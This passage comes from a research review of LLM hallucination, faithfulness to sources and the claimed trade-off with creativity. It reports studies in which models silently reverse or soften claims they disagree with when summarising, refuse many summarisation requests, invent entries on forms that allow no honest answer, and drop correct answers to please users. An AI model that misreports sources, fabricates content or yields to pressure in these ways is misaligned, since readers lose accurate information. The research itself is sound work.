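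This result may have a simpler cause than a conflict between following instructions and staying faithful to a source. Wu and colleagues removed examples with source documents from the instruction data to keep the two kinds of training separate. The second stage of training therefore included no tasks that required faithfulness to a source, and the model may have lost its tendency to stick to one. The summarising prompt also included the instruction "Do not include new information", which the model followed less well after instruction tuning.

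Mixing both kinds of data helped. Wu and colleagues then had the model trained on the mix write several responses, scored them for faithfulness and instruction following, and trained it further on the best. Training on 8,000 such examples raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, while instruction following held steady. The conflict is probably not fundamental, since careful selection of examples can reduce it this much. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) takes a related approach and includes relevant passages in the training examples to improve grounding.

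Later work mostly tests whether a tuned model accepts a supplied claim that contradicts what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally accept such claims at least as often as tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the tuned version agreeing 18.1% more. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuned models are more sceptical of short, unsupported contradictions but remain easy to persuade with a coherent false passage. A sceptical model may be both more factual and less faithful to the text it is given. Neither finding shows whether current instruction tuning makes models add unsupported details, as happened with LLaMA-7B.

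### Changing a claim the model disagrees with

Training can also make a model unfaithful when there is no gap to fill. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how models summarise claims that conflict with their beliefs or safety training. They created 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The two documents in a pair differ only in their main claim, which both present as the conclusion of a large study. One claim agrees with what the model believes and the other conflicts with it. The measure is:

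gap = share of agreeing documents summarised faithfully − share of conflicting documents summarised faithfully

A summary counts as faithful if it reports the source's claim as written, even if the model adds a separate note that the claim is false.

All the models had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap because it summarised only 67% of the conflicting documents faithfully.

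Zahraei and colleagues describe this as models silently overriding the source, but some models do it without warning far more often than others. On safety-related documents, one version of Tülu 3 70B reversed the claim without warning in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% of cases and refused to summarize in 46.6%. The study counts a refusal as unfaithful, although a reader who gets no summary at least knows that something is missing.

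Most of Tülu's gap appeared during *preference training*, in which developers show the model pairs of responses and train it to favour one over the other. The gap for Tülu 3 70B rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points at this stage. To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of an 8-billion-parameter model with pairs that favoured faithful summaries of conflicting claims, which reduced its gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The choice of preferred responses therefore affects the gap, although about half of it remained.

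In another experiment, removing the safety data from training improved faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points after preference training, but only narrowed the overall gap from 21.8 to 20.2 points. It also made the model slightly less faithful to documents with false factual or mathematical claims. Safety training explains part of the problem, and the model's reliance on its own knowledge seems to explain much of the rest.

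Telling the models to be faithful made most of them more faithful but made five of 15 less so. Before the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer by banning any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", and the model's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points. The instruction had removed the model's honest way to deal with a conflict, as a form without an escape value does.

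The artificial documents probably exaggerate how often models make the most serious error, reversing a claim without warning. Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, they summarised 37% to 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims. Only two of the 4,592 responses to these posts reversed a claim without warning.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from fabrication, because the model alters or suppresses something that is in the source. It also doesn't fit the compliance argument, because the model fails to comply with the user's request to summarise what a document claims.

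### A default "cannot answer" response

Anthropic's research on rhyming verse also examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declines a question. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model made up the answer that Batkin plays chess.

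On this account, a model is most likely to invent when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models decline more questions about made-up artworks than about obscure real ones. It might also help explain why open models accepted `express-fastrouter`, since Express is a very well-known JavaScript package, though nobody has traced that case. The intervention shows that these features can cause an invention in one older model. It is unknown how many ordinary inventions they cause, and a different mechanism may be involved when a form's sentiment is missing.

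Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, make a more direct link to compliance. They looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether an answer to a trivia question will be wrong. In six open models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons predicted this with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues then turned the activity of these neurons up or down. Turning it up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, repeat misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected and help with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when the result is false or unsafe.

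One of the four tests supports that interpretation only weakly. A model that repeats a false claim from a supplied passage is faithful to the passage, which is what Zahraei and colleagues want from a summary.

The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, before any instruction tuning. If they represent over-compliance, instruction tuning didn't create it. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that switching off neurons identified in a similar way barely changed hallucination rates in three small models. The neurons seem to predict wrong answers well, and changing them affects how readily a model goes along with the user, but there is little evidence that they cause the wrong answers.

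### When one developer's models differ

The third premise is true of many forms, but a model doesn't have to invent an answer when a form allows no honest one. In Usman's PhantomFill test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every such form about social-media posts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in 90% of them with invented reactions. Anthropic made both models, so its general incentives and published norms can't explain the difference.

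The two models could differ in their training examples, in how much weight Anthropic gave to completing a task, or in how well they notice that information is missing. Anthropic hasn't published enough about either model for outsiders to tell, and neither has OpenAI about o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. For commercial models, any explanation based on compliance training is therefore an inference from their behavior and from experiments on much smaller models.

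A more direct test would train several copies of one model to fill in forms, varying only how much of the reward depends on completing every field. If compliance training causes invention, the copies with the strongest reward for completion should invent the most entries when information is missing. Some copies should also see forms they can't fill in honestly, with a reward for saying so. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of such examples could make a large difference, but their models always had permission to say "I don't know".

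## Whether creativity and faithfulness trade off

Rewarding a model for leaving gaps blank would make its stories worse if the same ability produces both invented facts and good stories. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the strong version of this claim, that the mechanisms behind creative writing "necessarily increase hallucination risk". If they are right, a shop that wants a lively description of its portable speaker has to accept a higher risk that the model will invent the battery life.

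### Fiction and invented facts

In a story about a hiker who shelters from a storm with a talking fox, the fox is new but doesn't count as invented content, because nobody presents it as real.

An advert written as a story is harder to classify. If a hiker's speaker plays for twenty hours while a fox sings along, many customers will ignore the singing fox but believe that the speaker can play for twenty hours.

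A factual text also leaves room for creativity. The model can open with an unexpected feature, find a fresh comparison for 640 grams or avoid stock advertising phrases without adding anything the sheet doesn't support. The shop needs to know whether a model that does this well, or that writes good fiction, is also more likely to make up facts when the task forbids it.

### How researchers score creativity

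Most definitions of creativity require an idea to be both new and good. *Creative Priming* (2026) applies this to language models by requiring a response to be high-quality and different from a reference set of other responses. The choice of reference set matters because an idea can be new to whoever produced it without being new to the world.

In practice, many tests score mainly one half of the definition.

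| Measure | What the model has to do | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task (DAT) | List words that are as unrelated as possible | Greater average distance in meaning between the words |
| Alternative Uses Test (AUT) | Suggest unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick | Uses far from the object's normal function |
| Surprise score | Write a story of up to five sentences that includes three given words | Bigger jumps in meaning from one sentence to the next |
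| CS4 | Revise a story to meet a list of requirements | Coherence and requirements met, according to a judge model |
| NeoCoder | Solve a programming problem without using certain techniques | Working code that obeys the ban or, on a separate score, techniques that no human solution used |

To measure distance in meaning, a program converts each word or sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a story of n sentences, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, give the surprise score as:

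surprise = 2 / (n − 1) × (sum of the distances between each sentence and the one before it)

They cite earlier work in which this score correlated well with experts' judgements of creativity. But a story that jumps between unrelated subjects, such as a petrol pump, a glacier and a tax return, would score well even if it made no sense.

The DAT has the same weakness, because a list of random words scores very well on it. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) therefore gives the model a cue word and counts novelty only if the answers fit the cue. Basic models tended to produce novel words that fitted the cue poorly, which would have raised their scores on the ordinary DAT. More advanced models balanced novelty and fit better.

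A model can also score well on one list while repeating the same words across many lists. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found that open models' ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of their DAT output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families tested.

A score based only on novelty will tend to rise with any change that makes a model's output less predictable. Many of those changes will also cause errors, so the score can suggest a trade-off between creativity and faithfulness even if good writing doesn't depend on mistakes.

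### What temperature does

The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. If the model gives option i a score of s_i, its probability at temperature T is:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all options j)

The table shows the probabilities for three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Option with score 2 | Option with score 1 | Option with score 0 |
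|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A single temperature for the whole text can't add variety only where it is welcome. Suppose the options are three ways to continue the story about the hiker, which may all be good. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance of a less obvious one from 13% to 49%. If the options are instead three weights for the speaker, and only the most likely one, 640 grams, is on the sheet, the same change increases the chance of a wrong weight by the same amount.

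The risk is lower than in the example for facts that a model can copy from a document, because the right option usually has a much bigger lead. With two options and a lead of 10, the chance of picking the wrong one is about 0.005% at temperature 1 and 0.7% at temperature 2. A high temperature therefore adds errors mainly where no option has a large lead.

A low temperature doesn't remove errors, since the highest-scoring token may be wrong. In tests by Djire and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero only slightly reduced the number of invented package names, so random sampling wasn't the main cause.

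*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured both creativity and hallucination in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions and real search queries, 50 times per question, and every question had at least three accepted answers. The paper defined hallucination as the share of answers that were wrong, and creativity as the number of distinct correct answers after a program had grouped those with similar meanings. Both measures rose when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.0.

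We would roughly expect this from the formula, since a flatter set of probabilities produces more kinds of right answer and more wrong ones. This variety is also a narrow kind of creativity, because some accepted answers to a trivia question may be different names for the same thing, and a user who asks only once doesn't benefit from it.

He and colleagues also report that larger models were both more creative and more prone to hallucination. But their 13-billion-parameter model belongs to an older generation than their 8-billion one, so size wasn't the only difference.

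### Faithful replies that don't copy the source

Varied wording doesn't have to come from random choices. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, studied chatbots that have to use a supplied passage. In one conversation about the basketball player Stephen Curry, the passage covers his brother Seth's career. A model can copy the passage word for word, which is faithful but ignores the conversation. It can also reply in a conversational way but get the details about Seth wrong. The best reply in their example sounds natural without inventing anything. It says that Seth is also a professional player and has played for several teams, including the Charlotte Hornets.

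They compared *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, with *top-k sampling*, which picks at random from the k most likely ones. A judge model classified each reply as faithful or unfaithful to the passage. A separate "non-copying" score rises when a reply uses words from the passage without repeating long stretches of it. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

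| Parameters | Faithful, greedy | Faithful, sampling | Non-copying, greedy | Non-copying, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 90.5% | 85.4% | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| 7 billion | 91.2% | 88.7% | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| 14 billion | 91.9% | 91.6% | 39.3 | 43.8 |

Sampling reduced copying in all three models. It also reduced faithfulness, by 5.1 percentage points in the smallest model but only 0.3 in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. This suggests that the trade-off isn't a fixed property of language models, though three models from one family can't establish a general trend.

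Yang and colleagues then tried to get both benefits with a method called Collaborative Decoding, or CoDe. At each step, the software computes the model's token scores twice, with and without the passage, and blends them:

blended score = α × (score with the passage) + (1 − α) × (score without it)

The weight α rises when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, and when its predictions with and without the passage disagree. The model's own phrasing therefore has most influence where it doesn't conflict with the source. A second step favours tokens that are closely related to the passage. In one example, the model favoured "14 seasons" from memory for the length of Michael Jordan's career, and this step changed the choice to 15, the number in the passage.

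The next table compares CoDe with three other methods on the older Llama 2 7B. Context-aware decoding strengthens the influence of the passage but is not designed to keep the wording varied.

| Method | Faithful | Word variety | Non-copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

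CoDe had almost as much word variety as sampling and was more faithful than greedy decoding. But its non-copying score was no better than greedy decoding's, so the title's claim to have broken the trade-off holds for only some kinds of expressiveness. Human raters preferred CoDe to greedy decoding for creativity by only 1.25 to 1.

The result is still evidence that creativity and faithfulness don't have to conflict, since the same model became both more faithful and more varied. The conflict between instruction following and faithfulness in training also eased when researchers changed the method.

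### Three methods for reducing hallucination

If creativity depended on hallucination, any effective way to reduce hallucination should make models less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this result and tested three methods:

- In *Chain of Verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
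- *DoLa* compares the model's predictions at an early and a late layer (stages of its computation) and favours tokens whose scores rise between the two.
- *Retrieval* adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The researchers used up to five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model attempted the 199 programming problems in NeoCoder, with up to five techniques forbidden, and some also wrote stories for CS4. *Convergent* creativity means solving the problem within the rules. A program does this if it passes every test without using a forbidden technique. *Divergent* creativity means producing different ideas. NeoCoder measures it as the share of a program's techniques that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions to the same problem.

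| Method | Divergent creativity in programs | Divergent creativity in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher for the smallest Llama, 2% to 4% higher for two other models, mixed for Mistral 7B | About 2% to 8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | About 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher, with no clear direction | Not tested |

These are changes relative to each model's own baseline. None of the methods had much effect on convergent creativity.

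Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions push a model to consider alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. Perhaps any second draft would have helped, particularly with stories, which contain few facts to verify. Comparing checking questions with a plain instruction to rewrite would separate the two explanations.

The study is weaker evidence about hallucination than its title implies. It scored the outputs for creativity, so it can't show whether a method that made a text more varied also made it more accurate. The documents for retrieval were mostly coding tutorials and reference material, a poor match for contest problems framed as short stories. NeoCoder's divergent score also credits unusual techniques in programs that don't work.

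A follow-up experiment avoids that last problem. The researchers found that activity in the early layers best predicted divergent creativity. When they amplified the layers most closely linked to it and suppressed those least linked to it, Llama and Qwen-Coder produced more unusual programs without a drop in convergent creativity, meaning the programs were still about as likely to pass their tests. Correct code isn't the same as factual text, but this result is evidence against the idea that originality always reduces accuracy.

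### Stories with up to 39 requirements

CS4 tests whether a model can stay creative as its instructions become more specific. For each of 50 story ideas, GPT-4 writes a basic story, and the model under test revises it to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements. For a story about two people trying to preserve their relationship as they age, the requirements include a small coastal town, careers in science and the arts, flashbacks to their youth and an important scene in a café.

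The task asks for invention and strict compliance at the same time. The model can make up the name of the café, but leaving out the café scene is a constraint violation. CS4's main score is:

quality = coherence × share of requirements met

A story with a coherence rating of 4 out of 5 that meets 31 of 39 requirements scores 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.64. Banerjee and colleagues use this score to measure convergent creativity in stories, although it doesn't include originality. CS4 scores diversity separately, by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a story that are distinct. Shares of 90%, 95% and 98% give a diversity score of about 0.84, but random words would score close to 1.

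Chain of Verification's gains in diversity stayed fairly steady as the number of requirements rose from 7 to 39. But each gain is measured against the same model's ordinary stories with the same number of requirements, so the gains don't show whether those stories become less varied as requirements are added. The main score would probably fall anyway, because models break more rules when they have more to follow. A lower score would show a limit on instruction following, and the writing might still be as original as before.

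### What the theorems on breadth prove

Computer scientists have also proved theorems about a conflict between *validity*, producing only correct text, and *breadth*, covering the full range of correct text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this conflict through a game in which a language is an infinite set of strings. The generator has a numbered list of candidate languages but doesn't know which one is the target. An opponent reveals strings from the target one at a time, in any order, and after each one the generator must produce a new string. The generator succeeds if it eventually stops producing strings outside the target.

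A generator can always succeed at this, whatever is on the list. But the method in the original proof restricts its output more and more, and can end up covering a vanishing share of the target.

In an example with numbers instead of strings, one candidate language contains every positive whole number. Each of the others contains the numbers from 1 to some limit, plus all the square numbers. After the opponent has revealed 1 to 10, the target could be every number, or only 1 to 10 and the squares. A generator that outputs only squares will never make a mistake, but if the target is every number, it will miss almost all of them because squares become very rare as numbers get larger.

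*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines breadth as the ability to produce every string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. It proves that, for most collections of candidates, no generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can have both breadth and validity. The two conflict whenever examples alone can't reliably identify the target, as in the number game.

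The proof assumes the generator is given only correct examples. If it is also given strings labelled as incorrect, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for any numbered list of candidates. In the number game, learning that 11 is not in the target rules out the candidate "every number". Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest feedback after pretraining could be crucial for reducing hallucination without making a model repetitive.

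The conflict is also milder under a less demanding definition of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, prove that a generator can always cover some fixed fraction of the target and still eventually stop making mistakes. They later raised the fraction to one half. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can always reveal the other half first.

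The number game shows how this is possible. If the opponent reveals 23, which isn't a square, the target must contain every number from 1 to 23, so the generator can fill any gaps in that range. If there are no gaps, it makes a single guess at the next number up, which may be wrong, and then waits for the opponent to reveal another non-square. If the target has a limit, the opponent eventually runs out of new non-squares and the generator stops making mistakes. If the target is every number, the guesses keep extending the range.

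Waiting becomes a problem when there are deadlines. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for a string only if the generator produces it by a deadline, with earlier deadlines for simpler or more plausible strings. The opponent can then reveal only squares for a very long time. For some collections, including this one, any generator that eventually stops making mistakes produces a vanishing share of the target on time.

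A generator that is allowed a few mistakes can get back to one half if it keeps taking risks at a rate that falls towards zero, provided the deadlines aren't too tight. Suppose the i-th number is due by step i². About 1,000 numbers are then due in the first million steps, so the generator needs on the order of 1,000 risky guesses, or 0.1% of its outputs. This is the clearest theoretical case in which allowing a very small amount of hallucination increases breadth.

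Allowing more errors doesn't always help a generator cover more of its target. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow errors to continue forever and construct collections for which no error rate, however high, increases that coverage. These collections are too large to put in a numbered list.

Covering half of a language can also leave large gaps in it. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every large region, but for some collections of languages the most coverage that can be guaranteed is zero. The practical equivalent would be a model that writes about many subjects but neglects a particular topic or style.

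These theorems concern everything a generator can produce over an endless game. A shop needs only one true and readable description of its speaker, whether or not the model could have written all the others. The shop also supplies the facts, while the generator in the game has to infer what is valid from examples. The generator must also produce a string at every step, so it can't do the equivalent of leaving a field blank. The theorems show a difficulty in learning from correct text alone, but they don't imply that any particular description must be dull or false.

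### Switching off components linked to creativity

Glazer and colleagues looked for the trade-off inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They divided each model into small components and disabled each one in turn by fixing its output at its average value, so that it no longer varied with the text. They ranked the components by how much disabling them reduced creativity, as measured by the surprise score and CS4, and selected the top ten in each model.

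They then disabled these components while the models answered 2,000 trivia questions and 2,000 search queries. Disabling several of the ten improved accuracy by far more than disabling 200 randomly chosen components did. Llama had named Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, but with one component disabled it correctly answered Jabba the Hutt. Answers stayed about the same length, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

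This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the components and measured the effects. But they had chosen all ten because disabling them reduced creativity, and only some of the ten clearly improved accuracy when disabled. A component can apparently matter for stories without causing wrong answers, which weakens the paper's warning that any intervention on creativity-linked components will also affect factual accuracy.

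### Steering models towards and away from creativity

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues had each model write 50 pairs of stories from the same cue words. One prompt asked for an unconventional story and the other for a straightforward one. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a "creativity direction", which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity as it wrote. The table shows the effect on trivia accuracy and on the surprise score for stories.

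| Steering strength | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points and cut surprise by about a quarter. Steering Qwen towards creativity lowered its accuracy by 11 points and raised surprise by only 5%. Strong steering in any direction might disrupt a model, and adding random directions of the same size would show how much of that loss is unrelated to creativity. But disruption can't easily explain why steering away from creativity raised accuracy.

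The ratio between the changes in surprise and accuracy wasn't constant either. At a strength of −1.5, Llama's surprise score was 0.036, even lower than at −2, but its accuracy was the same as with no steering.

The researchers also computed a "hallucination direction" from the difference between a model's wrong and right trivia answers. Its cosine similarity to the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposites.

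The control was a direction for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. In Llama, it was nearly unrelated to the creativity and hallucination directions, with similarities of −0.07 and −0.13. In Qwen, the similarities were −0.46 and −0.39, so both directions overlap with negative sentiment. This overlap explains little of their alignment with each other, since removing the sentiment part from both would still leave a similarity of about 0.69.

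The effects mostly carried over to other creativity tests. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Test from 19.3 to 28.6, and steering away from it lowered both models' scores on that test and the DAT. Steering away from factual accuracy raised both models' scores on both tests, except Llama's DAT score, which barely changed.

The shared direction may represent a general preference for less typical responses rather than creativity itself. The unconventional prompt told the models to avoid the obvious storyline, and the surprise score rewards unexpected turns. A wrong trivia answer may also be a less typical response that the model gives when it is unsure. If so, steering away from the direction would be a little like lowering the temperature, and the experiment would show that unpredictability causes errors. A writer can be original in ways that the surprise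 score doesn't measure.

### Why wrong trivia answers are a poor test of faithfulness

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural feature of how current models represent and generate text. Their evidence is narrower, because they count a model as hallucinating when it gives a wrong answer to a factual question. Their prompt asked for a single word or phrase and supplied no document. A wrong answer such as "Greedo" still follows that instruction and contradicts no source, so it is a factual error but not a faithfulness error.

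GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience and on Usman's social-media posts were very different, so errors from memory can be a poor guide to what a model does with a supplied text. Disabling a component might help a model remember Jabba the Hutt without affecting whether it makes up a battery life.

The scoring also marks some true answers as wrong. When asked in which decade of the 17th century the New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered "1645", which is the correct year, but the accepted answer was "1640s". With a component disabled, it gave the decade and was marked correct. The change made Qwen follow the question more closely but didn't correct a factual error, so at least some of the gain in accuracy isn't a reduction in hallucination.

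It is also unclear whether the results apply to larger models. Glazer and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and list this among their limitations. In the Qwen tests by Yang and colleagues, the downside of more varied wording almost disappeared as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Although this is a different trade-off, it is a good reason not to assume that a conflict found in two small models also exists in the leading ones.

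Even in these two models, the conflict might not matter much to someone who does one kind of task at a time. The software could steer the model away from creativity for trivia and leave it unsteered for stories. Glazer and colleagues suggest that future models could keep creative and factual modes more separate. Switching would be harder for the advert about the hiker, which needs both a newly invented fox and the battery life given on the sheet.
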